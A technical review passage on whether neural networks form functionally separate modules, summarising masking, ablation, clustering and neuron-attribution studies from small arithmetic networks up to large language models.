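The inverse masks show that addition and multiplication were not fully separate, although the masks alone make every pair of tasks look perfectly separate. Removing addition's weights from the feedforward network left multiplication at 69%, but removing multiplication's weights, which were about 3.8 times as numerous, ruined both operations. In the LSTM, either removal ruined both. The two masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers, so the networks had specialized to some degree, but not enough that one operation could be removed without damaging the other.

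The errors also differed between the networks. With only the weights for addition, the feedforward network added the numbers even when instructed to multiply them. The LSTM mostly gave answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

Removing the weights in one sum's mask barely affected the other sum, so the networks had learned to add twice. Part of this result is trivial, because the removal also cuts a sum's own inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test by removing only hidden-layer weights. In the input and output layers, they kept the weights that a mask for the full task had selected. Without the hidden weights for a + b, the LSTM scored 16% on a + b and 97% on c + d. The feedforward network scored 7% and 62%.

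They then removed the same hidden weights but left the input and output layers intact. Accuracy was around 90% on both sums, including the one whose weights they had removed, although those weights had looked necessary when the surrounding layers were also trimmed. They suggest that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each do the addition, but they could not fully explain the result. Removing the weights that a skill seems to need may therefore fail to delete it, since a real deletion normally leaves the rest of the model intact.

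To check whether the method can detect shared weights, the researchers copied one sum's input and output weights over those of the other, so that nothing in the hidden layers distinguished the two sums. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly there.

In the two experiments, weight sharing depended more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the operations. Different operations with the same inputs and outputs shared more weights than identical operations with separate inputs and outputs. The exact amount of sharing is less informative because it changed with the size of the network, and networks too small for their task shared more.

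Csordás and colleagues think reuse is rare because routing is hard to learn. To use one adder for two sums, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the adder in the same form and send each answer to the right place. An ordinary network has only its weights to do both this routing and the arithmetic, so learning a second adder is apparently easier.

### Digits, commands and photographs

The next test, permuted MNIST, made reuse even easier. Each task applies a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of handwritten digits, so a network that can read ordinary digits needs only a new first layer to undo the shuffle. The researchers trained one network on eleven shuffles in turn, this time learning the masks and the weights together. After each task they froze the weights in use, except in the first layer, which they reset every time. The same later layers could have served every task, but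 tasks shared less than 20% of the weights in those layers while many weights were still free, and sharing rose only as free weights ran out.

The researchers could force more sharing by starting each new mask with a strong preference for weights already in use, but that requires knowing in advance which tasks should share weights.

SCAN is a set of commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". In one version, the training examples include "jump" only on its own, and the test examples combine it with other words. Ordinary networks do badly on this test. Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on all the commands, so that both could handle the combinations. They then trained masks on the restricted examples. If the networks had learned general rules, the weights needed for "walk twice"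 should also have been enough for "jump twice". But accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights for the "jump" output, so the network seems to have learned separate patterns for when to produce it.

They found the same thing in the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school problems. They trained transformers on five kinds of problem, including sorting, differentiation and linear equations, at all levels of difficulty. Masks trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones than the full networks did, although easy and hard problems follow the same rules. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets contain some easy problems.

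Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, object that these tests did not target the weights that implement a general operation such as "repeat". A network could have one subnetwork for repeating and separate weights that connect "jump" to it. Training a mask without "jump twice" would not favor keeping those connecting weights, and the result would look the same as a failure to reuse the rule. The double-addition experiment is better evidence against reuse, because there the researchers looked for the operation itself.

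The last experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Csordás and colleagues trained each mask on nine classes and tested it on all ten, keeping the output layer's connections to the missing class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network, and by almost 100% for some classes in the much deeper ResNet-110. Accuracy on other classes fell little. When the mask was trained without aeroplanes, the network tended to classify them as birds or ships, which often have the same blue background. Dropout made accuracy on the missing class fall further, so it made the small network depend more on weights specific to one class. Filan and colleagues had found that dropout also made networks more clusterable.

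The training of the masks may have contributed to these losses, so they may not be clean removals of single abilities. In a data set without aeroplanes, "aeroplane" is always a wrong answer, so a mask can reduce its error by dropping weights that lead to that answer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from this and how much came from removing weights used only to recognize aeroplanes.

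### Masks on untrained networks

A more general version of this problem applies to every mask. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) learned masks for networks that had never been trained. They froze the random starting weights and learned only which ones to keep. On MNIST, a fully connected network reached 95.3% accuracy this way, compared with 97.7% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, masked random convolutional networks reached up to 65.4%, and up to 76.3% when the researchers enlarged the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. The best of these networks reached 78.3% with ordinary training.

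Those random weights had not been trained to recognize digits, but the MNIST network had about 266,000 of them and therefore 2<sup>266,000</sup> possible masks, and a search through that many subnetworks can find one that works. As Zhou and colleagues put it, "masking is training". *Slot Machines* (2021) reports a similar result on ImageNet, where part of a random ResNet-50 matched a smaller trained network, ResNet-34. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) applies the technique to translation.

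A masked network that adds perfectly is weak evidence that training formed an adder from the weights the mask keeps. Those weights are sufficient for addition, but the search for the mask may have created the adder by selecting them, and the intact network might add in some other way.

The objection is weaker for the inverse mask, which tests whether the weights are necessary. Training rewards a mask for doing its subtask with few weights, but it doesn't reward the inverse for failing at that subtask or doing well at the others. If removing the mask's weights ruins addition and spares another task, the search for the mask is unlikely to have produced that pattern by itself. Damage to both tasks is harder to interpret, since almost any large removal does some harm.

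Csordás and colleagues knew of the random-network results, so they checked whether their masks had created a new calculation. They masked only half of each network, either the early or the late layers, and left the other half intact. If masking had created a new calculation, the masked half should not work with the unmasked half. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, except that a large feedforward network trained on the two sums did noticeably worse when they masked its early layers. A smaller version did not have this problem. They suspect that the large network combined several parallel routes and that the mask cut some of them in half.

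### Trained networks against random ones

A more direct control is to run the whole procedure on random networks and compare the results. Béna and Goodman did this and report that their masks performed substantially better on trained networks. Lepori and colleagues also compared the inverses of their masks.

Their networks had to find the odd one out among four images or four sentences. In one task, three of the images showed two shapes, one inside the other and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning the combination as a whole. The researchers trained a mask for each check and tested each mask on cases where the odd image broke only the "inside" rule and cases where it broke only the "touching" rule. If the checks are separate, the mask for "inside" should do better on the first kind of case,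 and its inverse should do better on the second.

Many of the trained networks showed this pattern. In random networks, masks could also select weights that performed one check and not the other, but removing those weights had different effects. In ResNet-50, an image model, removing them left accuracy at chance on both checks. In BERT-Small, a small language model, the remaining weights often did better on the check that the removed weights could perform than on the other, the opposite of what would happen if the checks used separate weights.

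The masks reveal little by themselves. In six comparisons between trained and random ResNet-50 models, the selectivity of the masks never differed significantly (at the 5% level), but the selectivity of the damage from removing them differed in three. For BERT-Small, the masks differed in three of four comparisons and the damage in all four. So half of the ResNet-50 results, including both checks in the inside-and-touching task, give no good evidence that training had separated the checks.

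The control also slightly favors the trained networks. Lepori and colleagues chose masking settings, such as the starting layer, partly by how well the trained networks' inverse masks showed the expected pattern, and then used the same settings for the random networks. An untrained network also has no skill to lose, so chance accuracy after a removal is unsurprising. The control does show that learning a mask is not enough to produce the full pattern.

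Repeated runs test whether training a mask finds the same weights each time. Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each of 100 pairs of image classes and found an average IoU of 0.93. Lepori and colleagues trained three masks for each check in one ResNet-50. For "inside", the masks had an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer. For a check on the number of shapes, the IoU ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. Several different sets of weights could apparently do the counting, so finding one set doesn't show where the ability is located.

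### Reuse where inputs and outputs coincide

Lepori and colleagues found separate weights for separate checks, which is evidence of specialization. A better test for reuse is whether related operations depend on the same parts. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, such as copying, reversing or repeating it. They learned masks over its activations and replaced the activations outside each mask with their averages. They tested the method on small transformers compiled from programs, where they already knew which neurons were relevant, and it recovered all of them.

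In the trained transformer, related operations overlapped noticeably. The masks for repeating a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and doubling its last symbol could also do much of the copying task. All ten operations read and write symbols through the same inputs and outputs, the condition under which Csordás and colleagues found sharing, so this overlap does not necessarily contradict the claim that networks fail to reuse parts. Overlapping activations are also weaker evidence of reuse than overlapping weights, since two tasks can use the same neuron with different weights.

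In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks to compute a + b, ab, a<sup>2</sup>, b<sup>2</sup> and a(a + b) from the same two numbers, with a separate output for each result. For each operation, they scored each weight by how much the output changed when they set it to zero, then kept roughly the top quarter in each layer. The random-network objection applies less to this method because they did not search for a combination of weights that gave the right answers. However, the method can miss weights that duplicate each other, as can any test that removes one part at a time.

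Weights in the early layers served several operations, while those in the later layers were more specific. Shi and colleagues suggest that each layer makes the operations easier to separate. The pattern also fits the rule about location, because these networks had shared inputs and separate outputs.

An L1 penalty made the difference larger. On a scale where higher values mean that a weight's influence is concentrated on fewer operations, the deepest hidden layer scored 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. An L2 penalty had much less effect. In Filan and colleagues' image classifiers, an L1 penalty made networks far less clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. The networks and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but training that makes weights more specific to a task does not necessarily make them cluster.

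Shi and colleagues then computed a(a + b) by combining the subnetworks for simpler operations. They ran the addition subnetwork, rounded its output to binary digits, and passed the result to the multiplication subnetwork together with a. Without retraining, this combination matched or outperformed the full network when the L1 penalty was strong. The subnetworks were therefore reusable, but the researchers had to do the routing themselves.

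## Whether separate blocks take on separate jobs

Researchers who train networks to have separate blocks usually hope that each block will do a separate job. Filan and colleagues hope that controlling clusterability will let engineers divide a network into meaningful clusters. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) assigns each neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections during training, in the hope that the resulting modules will be easier to interpret.

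Separate blocks might be expected to take on separate jobs because a block with few outside connections receives little information from other blocks and has to work mainly with its own inputs. If the task divides into pieces that need little communication with each other, giving each block one piece makes good use of the few connections available. Soligo and colleagues point to the brain, where functional modularity arises alongside a wiring pattern that may have evolved partly to save space and energy.

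Separate blocks may not take on separate jobs, because training rewards correct answers rather than economical use of connections. If the connections between blocks can carry more information than the task requires, both blocks can work on both parts of the task. Blocks may also duplicate each other's work, as happened when Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice. Testing whether blocks specialize therefore requires measuring structure and function separately in the same network.

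### Two modules and two digits

Béna and Goodman built the modules into their networks, so they didn't have to search for them. In the main experiment, each network has two recurrent modules of 25 neurons. Each module is fully connected internally, but only a fraction p of the 625 (25 × 25) possible connections run from each module to the other. Each module receives its own image of a handwritten digit and has its own outputs. The module with the highest single output value decides the network's answer.

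The network has to return the first digit if the two digits have the same parity (both odd or both even) and the second digit if they don't. In the researchers' example, the digits are 0 and 3, so the correct answer is 3. This task suits a division of labour because each module can recognize its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Q follows directly from p if one counts connections and ignores their weights. With n neurons per module, there are 2n<sup>2</sup> connections inside the modules and 2pn<sup>2</sup> between them, so a share of 1/(1 + p) lies inside. Random placement would put half of them inside, because the modules are the same size. The difference is

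Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)).

For modules of 25 neurons, this gives:

| p | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

With two equal modules, the modularity measure Q can't exceed 0.5. Béna and Goodman treat values above 0.4 as very modular, but a Q of 0.4 still allows about 69 connections in each direction between the modules, even though the task needs only one bit.

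### Three measures of specialization

The researchers measured how closely each module was linked to each digit in three ways, which correspond to three of the properties they took from Fodor:

- Probing tests whether a module carries out a sub-function. The researchers freeze the trained network and train a new one to identify a digit from one module's output alone.
- Ablation tests separate modifiability. They train a new readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then mask one module and see how far accuracy falls for each digit.
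- Correlation tests domain specificity. They compare a module's activations for pairs of inputs that share one digit. If the activations stay similar when the other digit changes, the module responds mainly to the shared one.

Let M(m, k) be the result for module m and digit k, and b the value one would expect if there were no link, such as 10% accuracy for guessing among ten digits. The researchers rescale M to (M − b)/(1 − b), so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. They then subtract a module's score for the second digit from its score for the first to get F<sub>m</sub>, and define the network's specialization as

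F = |F<sub>1</sub> − F<sub>2</sub>|/2.

Suppose a probe on module 1 identifies the first digit 91% of the time and the second 37% of the time. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.3, so F<sub>1</sub> is 0.6. If module 2 has the reverse scores, F<sub>2</sub> is −0.6 and F is 0.6. If both digits are equally readable from both modules, F is 0, no matter how well the network does the task.

All three measures showed only weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4, but rose sharply as Q approached its maximum. Task accuracy, by contrast, increased with p, partly because more connections mean more parameters, so the most specialized networks were not the most accurate.

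The rise is sharp partly because Q changes little as connections are removed. Going from 69 connections to one raises Q only from 0.40 to 0.498, and the relationship looks clearer when plotted against the logarithm of p. Q also does not depend on the size of the modules. At p = 0.01 it is 0.49 for any size, but modules of 25 neurons have about six connections in each direction and modules of 100 neurons have 100. An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), used the larger modules and partly different measures. Two of its three measures began to rise only above a Q of 0.49.

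The earlier version also identifies a problem with interpreting the probing results. A readout retrained on a module's full activations could identify digits very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random. In a network with separate inputs, a probe will therefore usually identify the digit a module receives, and the score depends mainly on how much information about the other digit reaches the module. With no cross-connections, the module would look fully specialized before training began. High specialization near the maximum Q may therefore show only that information could not pass between modules.

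Despite this problem, the results still count against the claim that moderate structural modularity is enough to make modules specialize. The modules had separate inputs and a task that needed almost no communication, yet with a few dozen connections between them, each still held information about both digits. The ablation results followed the same trend, but they came from a newly trained readout rather than the network's own outputs, so they don't directly show how well the original network would perform without one of its modules.

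### When the modules specialize

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the size of the modules and the design of the network, and assessed specialization mainly with the probing measure. Making the two inputs more alike reduced specialization. When the network usually received the same digit in both inputs, identifying one digit gave a module good evidence about the other, and specialization disappeared. The modules specialized more strongly when they received letters from two separate sets, which made learning to read one set less useful for reading the other.

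Scarce resources increased specialization, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. With separate inputs, specialization depended mainly on the total number of connections between the modules, pn<sup>2</sup>, and increased as that number fell. With shared inputs, each module received both digits directly, so limiting communication had less effect. Specialization then depended mainly on the number of neurons per module, and began when each module was too small to recognize both digits by itself. Networks with shared inputs were much less specialized overall.

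The arrangement of the outputs also affected specialization. In the main experiment each module had its own outputs, and one module often took over all the decisions. It then needed information about both digits, which lowered its specialization score. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is also a division of labour, with one module deciding and the other providing context, but their measures don't detect it. Networks were more specialized when both modules fed a shared set of outputs. The main experiment therefore combined the inputs most favourable to specialization with the less favourable outputs, so its weak result should not be taken as typical of every two-module design.

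Adding a bottleneck, a layer of only five neurons between the modules and the outputs, also increased specialization. The researchers suggest that the bottleneck prevents the output layer from doing much of the recognition, which leaves more of it to the modules.

Specialization also changed while the network was running. The researchers measured it at every time step in networks with separate inputs and shared outputs. When the pictures stayed the same and the modules had many connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed at the lower level. When each step added fresh noise to the pictures, continued communication was useful and specialization kept falling. In a third version, where the digits appeared at random times, both modules specialized in the same digit if it was the only one visible. Once both digits were visible, each module first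 specialized in its own digit, and then the difference faded.

Testing a module at a single moment could therefore give a misleading picture of what it does. It might look specialized early in the calculation but hold information about both digits by the end.

These experiments on small networks are enough to show that structural modularity doesn't guarantee functional modularity, but they can't show how often large networks have one without the other. Béna and Goodman add that the tasks might have been too simple for specialization to appear. They measured only the two modules they had built, so they could also have missed specialized groups of neurons that span both.

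### Modules that could divide the work perfectly

Modules that are complete networks of their own might do better if connections between modules are the main obstacle. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested such systems on data for which they knew the ideal division of labour. In the simplest version, the system received two random numbers and a label for the rule to apply to them, such as x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> or 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>. Each system had as many modules as there were rules, so each module could learn a different rule.

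The researchers compared four designs:

- Monolithic: a single large network receives the numbers and the label.
- Modular: each module computes an answer and a confidence score from the numbers and the label. The system adds the answers, weighted by confidence.
- Modular-op: the weights depend only on the label, so the numbers can't distract the system when it chooses a module.
- GT-Modular (for "ground truth"): the researchers assign one module to each rule in advance.

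They trained about 20,000 models in five sizes, on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. They tested ordinary feedforward networks, recurrent networks and attention (the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of a text), with rules suited to each. Every training step used new data, so a lack of examples could not cause any failure.

Mittal and colleagues distinguish poor specialization from collapse, in which a system leaves some modules unused. One of their measures of collapse is 1 − R × (the average weight of the least-used module), where R is the number of rules. It is 0 if the system uses all modules equally and 1 if it never uses one of them. One of their measures of specialization is

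1 − I/log R,

where I is the mutual information between rules and modules, or how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. It is 0 if every rule has its own module and 1 if the choice of module has nothing to do with the rule.

Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Two rules have a module each, the other two share a third module, and the fourth module is never active. The collapse score is then 1. The choice of module carries 1.5 bits of information about the rule, compared with 2 bits for a perfect division, so the specialization score is 1 − 1.5/2, or 0.25. A system that chose modules at random would have no collapse but a specialization score of 1, because it would use every module without giving each its own job.

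GT-Modular usually performed best, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules, so dividing the work well helped. But Mittal and colleagues found that Modular systems did not learn this division. They specialized better than random choices would, but far from perfectly, and both collapse and specialization got worse as the number of rules increased. Modular-op was only slightly better. Modular systems outperformed Monolithic ones by a small margin overall, but with few rules the Monolithic systems often did as well or better.

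The failure lies in training rather than in the architecture, because a Modular system can represent everything that GT-Modular can. Ordinary training did not divide the task between the networks, even though the networks were separate, the task was separable and dividing it would have helped.

The rules were artificial, however, and real tasks rarely come with a label for the right module or a known number of pieces. Mittal and colleagues also measured specialization by the weight each module received, not by removing modules. The two measures are closely related in this design, since removing a module with zero weight on a rule would not change the answer for that rule.

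### What clusters in ordinary networks do

Most networks have no modules built in. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters of neurons in such networks have separate functions. They applied spectral clustering to image classifiers, using 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. They clustered neurons by their weights or by correlations between their activations, either across the whole network or layer by layer.

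Hod and colleagues split clusters that spanned several layers into one piece per layer before testing, so the results describe pieces of clusters rather than whole ones. As a control, they compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

They measured each piece's importance and coherence. A piece is important if removing it lowers the network's overall accuracy, and coherent if its neurons seem to work on related things. One test of coherence takes the drop in accuracy for each class of image when the piece is removed, and subtracts the smallest drop from the largest. A large gap means that the piece matters more for some classes than for others, as one would expect if different pieces recognized different classes.

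Each comparison produced two statistics. The Fisher statistic shows whether an unusual number of pieces outperform their random controls. It is the average of −log p, where p is a piece's percentile among its controls and a low percentile means a high score. Pieces no different from random groups would average 0.98. The effect measure shows how much pieces differ from their controls on average. It is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a piece's score and μ is the mean score of its controls, so 1 means no difference and 1.05 means a score about 10% higher.

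For clusters found from the weights of the whole network, the results were:

| Network and data | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Class gap: Fisher | Class gap: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
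| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

Clustering found more pieces of high importance than chance would explain, but the typical piece was not always more important than a random group. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, for example, a few pieces mattered a great deal, while most mattered less than the random groups they were compared with.

The class gaps are more discouraging for the prospect of removing one ability at a time. The average effect was below 1 in every network and with every clustering method, so removing a piece typically produced a smaller gap between classes than removing random neurons. This may sometimes be because removing the piece did less damage overall. But in VGG-16, removing the pieces did more damage than removing random groups, and the damage was still spread more evenly across classes.

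Image classes may be the wrong units, since a group of neurons that detects wheels or fur would serve several classes. Hod and colleagues also generated, for each piece, an image that activated its neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can activate them all strongly, they probably respond to related features. By this test, the pieces were usually more coherent than random groups. For pieces found from the weights of two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, the effect measure was between 1.04 and 1.10.

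The largest effects, 1.33 and 1.38, came from clustering neurons by their activations in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10. The clustering method itself partly produces these effects, because neurons that tend to be active together are easier to activate with one image. In the same network, clusters found from weights scored 0.87 and 1.01. Hod and colleagues recommend using their methods to find groups worth closer study, and acknowledge that the tests don't identify what a group does.

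### Training networks to have separate blocks

The clusters in ordinary networks may be too weakly separated to test the claim fairly. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, therefore trained networks to have much clearer ones. Their clusterability score for a layer is

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters)/(sum of all squared weights).

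With k equal clusters, random weights give a C of about 1/k, or 0.5 for two clusters. The best two clusters the researchers found in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had a C of about 0.6, barely above chance. If all the weights were equal, this would correspond to a p of 0.67 in Béna and Goodman's networks and a Q of only 0.1.

To increase C, they divided each layer's neurons into four arbitrary groups of equal size and penalized weight between groups. Starting instead from groups found by spectral clustering gave no lasting advantage. The penalty could eliminate weight between groups entirely, as it did in a small transformer that learned modular addition.

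Golechha and colleagues then used ablation to test whether each cluster was necessary or sufficient for recognizing particular classes. In the network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another could recognize ships almost on its own. Clusters in a network trained without the penalty also specialized in particular classes, so this division of labour can't simply be credited to the penalty.

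The language models showed little sign of specialization. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and a single cluster usually could not make a correct prediction alone, with or without the penalty. They also fine-tuned Gemma on several categories of chemistry problem. Its clusters hardly specialized by category with or without the penalty, and the model performed better without it.

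An earlier version of the paper reported a more favourable result. Most examples needed only one or two of the four clusters in a model trained with the penalty, while many needed three or four in the ordinary model. The revised paper concludes instead that clustered models do not show more task specialization.

The penalty made circuits smaller. For each class in CIFAR-10, the researchers pruned the network to the parameters it needed to recognize that class. The circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one, and the difference ranged from 33% to 90% across classes. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but two small circuits can still share most of their parameters.

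In the language-model tests, the penalty applied to individual weight matrices in the feedforward layers, but the attention layers between them were unrestricted, so information could still mix between clusters. Blocks that stayed separate from input to output might behave differently. Golechha and colleagues also acknowledge that their clusters may have specialized at a finer or coarser level than the image classes and chemistry categories they tested.

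## Separable abilities in language models built without modules

Golechha and colleagues imposed blocks on language models and then looked for abilities in those blocks, with little success. Researchers have also started from the abilities and looked throughout large language models for the neurons each one depends on. They found stronger signs of functional modularity, even though the models were not designed or trained to be modular.

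### The dense transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and updates it over dozens of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so later components can use what earlier ones added.

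The feedforward network has one layer of hidden neurons. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write its output, leaving out the biases, as

FFN(x) = Σ σ(w<sub>i</sub> · x) v<sub>i</sub>,

where x is the token's vector, w<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>i</sub> are the weights into and out of neuron i, and σ is the activation function. If x matches w<sub>i</sub>, the neuron adds a multiple of v<sub>i</sub> to the vector. These networks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. In a dense transformer every token passes through all of them, and all the neurons in a layer read from and write to the same vector, so the design doesn't divide them into blocks.

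### Scoring a million neurons at once

The strongest case that functional modules emerge anyway comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), including arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of computer code.
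- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as judging whether an object will float.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

Many of these exact tasks have no brain data behind them, so the researchers describe their assignment to domains as a well-motivated hypothesis.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, or pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". One could test whether a neuron matters for this choice by running the model on the first prompt with the neuron's activation from the second and measuring how much the prediction changes. But the six models, which have 24 to 123 billion parameters, each contain between 1.3 and 2.5 million feedforward neurons, far too many to test one at a time.

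Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Each neuron's score is

(activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient is how quickly the model's preference for the correct answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 0.5. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5, or 1. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, which is only roughly true in a real network.

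Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals. This left between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

### Overlap and damage

Two tasks shared about 23% of their top neurons on average if they came from the same domain, and about 6% if they came from different domains (an intersection over union of 12.9% and 3.0%, respectively). All six models showed this difference. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups roughly matched the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

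The domains are "distinct" only in a loose sense, as regions of denser overlap without sharp edges. Two random sets of this size would share only about 0.1% of their neurons, so even tasks in different domains shared roughly sixty times as many as chance would predict. Two tasks in the same domain still shared less than a quarter of their top neurons.

Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected performance. While the model did one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with those from an alternative prompt for the task the model was doing. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 if they didn't.

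| Domain of the altered neurons | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language is the most clearly separable domain, because altering its neurons barely affected reasoning. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the loss was only 7.9 points and, averaged over the six models, did not differ significantly from the losses across domains. The overall average loss of 25.9 points also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two-thirds of the within-domain comparisons. If each domain counts equally, the average loss is 19.1 points.

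All four sets of neurons were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with additional language neurons in the early layers. Removing a layer therefore couldn't isolate one of these domains. The study did not score the models' weights, so it is evidence of functional modularity but doesn't show whether the connections also fall into groups.

Han and colleagues suggest that separation keeps computations from interfering with each other. A model often has to parse a sentence and reason about it at the same time, and a training update that improves one skill can damage another if both use the same neurons. In the brain, specialization might also save energy, but ordinary training doesn't penalize a language model for activating more neurons. The interference explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't test it directly.

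### Do the domains come from the prompts?

Tasks in one domain use similar words, so the overlap could reflect subject matter rather than how the model solves the problems. As a first check, Han and colleagues applied the same procedure to GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but answered both prompts correctly in only 3 to 9% of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Its overlap showed a much weaker domain pattern, which nearly disappeared without the language tasks.

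The data and procedure therefore don't produce the four domains in every model. The comparison is less helpful for separating reasoning from subject matter. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts, so changing the prompt had little effect on its output for attribution patching to detect. A larger model also differs from GPT-2 in both its grasp of subject matter and its reasoning.

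As a second, more direct check, the researchers measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways, from shared vocabulary to a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. Grouping the tasks by the best of these measures gave an agreement score of 0.39 with the four domains, half the 0.78 obtained from neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for prompt similarity. However, this effect was 0.14 with the sentence model, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three measures, so similar meaning probably explains part of the pattern. Prompt format may contribute too, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template.

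### More neurons and other kinds of ablation

The 0.1% cutoff is arbitrary, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cutoffs. The overlaps in the table are averages over six models, and the losses come from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain counted equally.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Loss within domain (points) | Loss across domains (points) |
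|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains was statistically significant at every cutoff, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 0.1%. It was much smaller in relative terms at larger cutoffs, however. Interfering with 5% of the neurons lowered the target domain's score by 43.0 points and the other domains' scores by 16.6. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of the growing overlap but not the growing damage. Only a few neurons seem to be highly specific to a domain, while many more are less specific.

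The type of ablation matters even more. Replacing an activation with its value from the alternative prompt doesn't simply remove information. A neuron that should have the high activation typical of a plural subject gets the low activation typical of a singular one, and this pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues therefore also tried setting the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to their average activation or to zero. The losses within each domain were:

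| Domain | Alternative prompt's activation | Average activation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Averaging or zeroing a domain's neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by less than one point, so the damage remained selective, but it was also small within the target domain. Zeroing the top physical-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on physical reasoning by 3.7 points. These neurons can steer the answer, but the model kept nearly all of its physical-reasoning ability without them.

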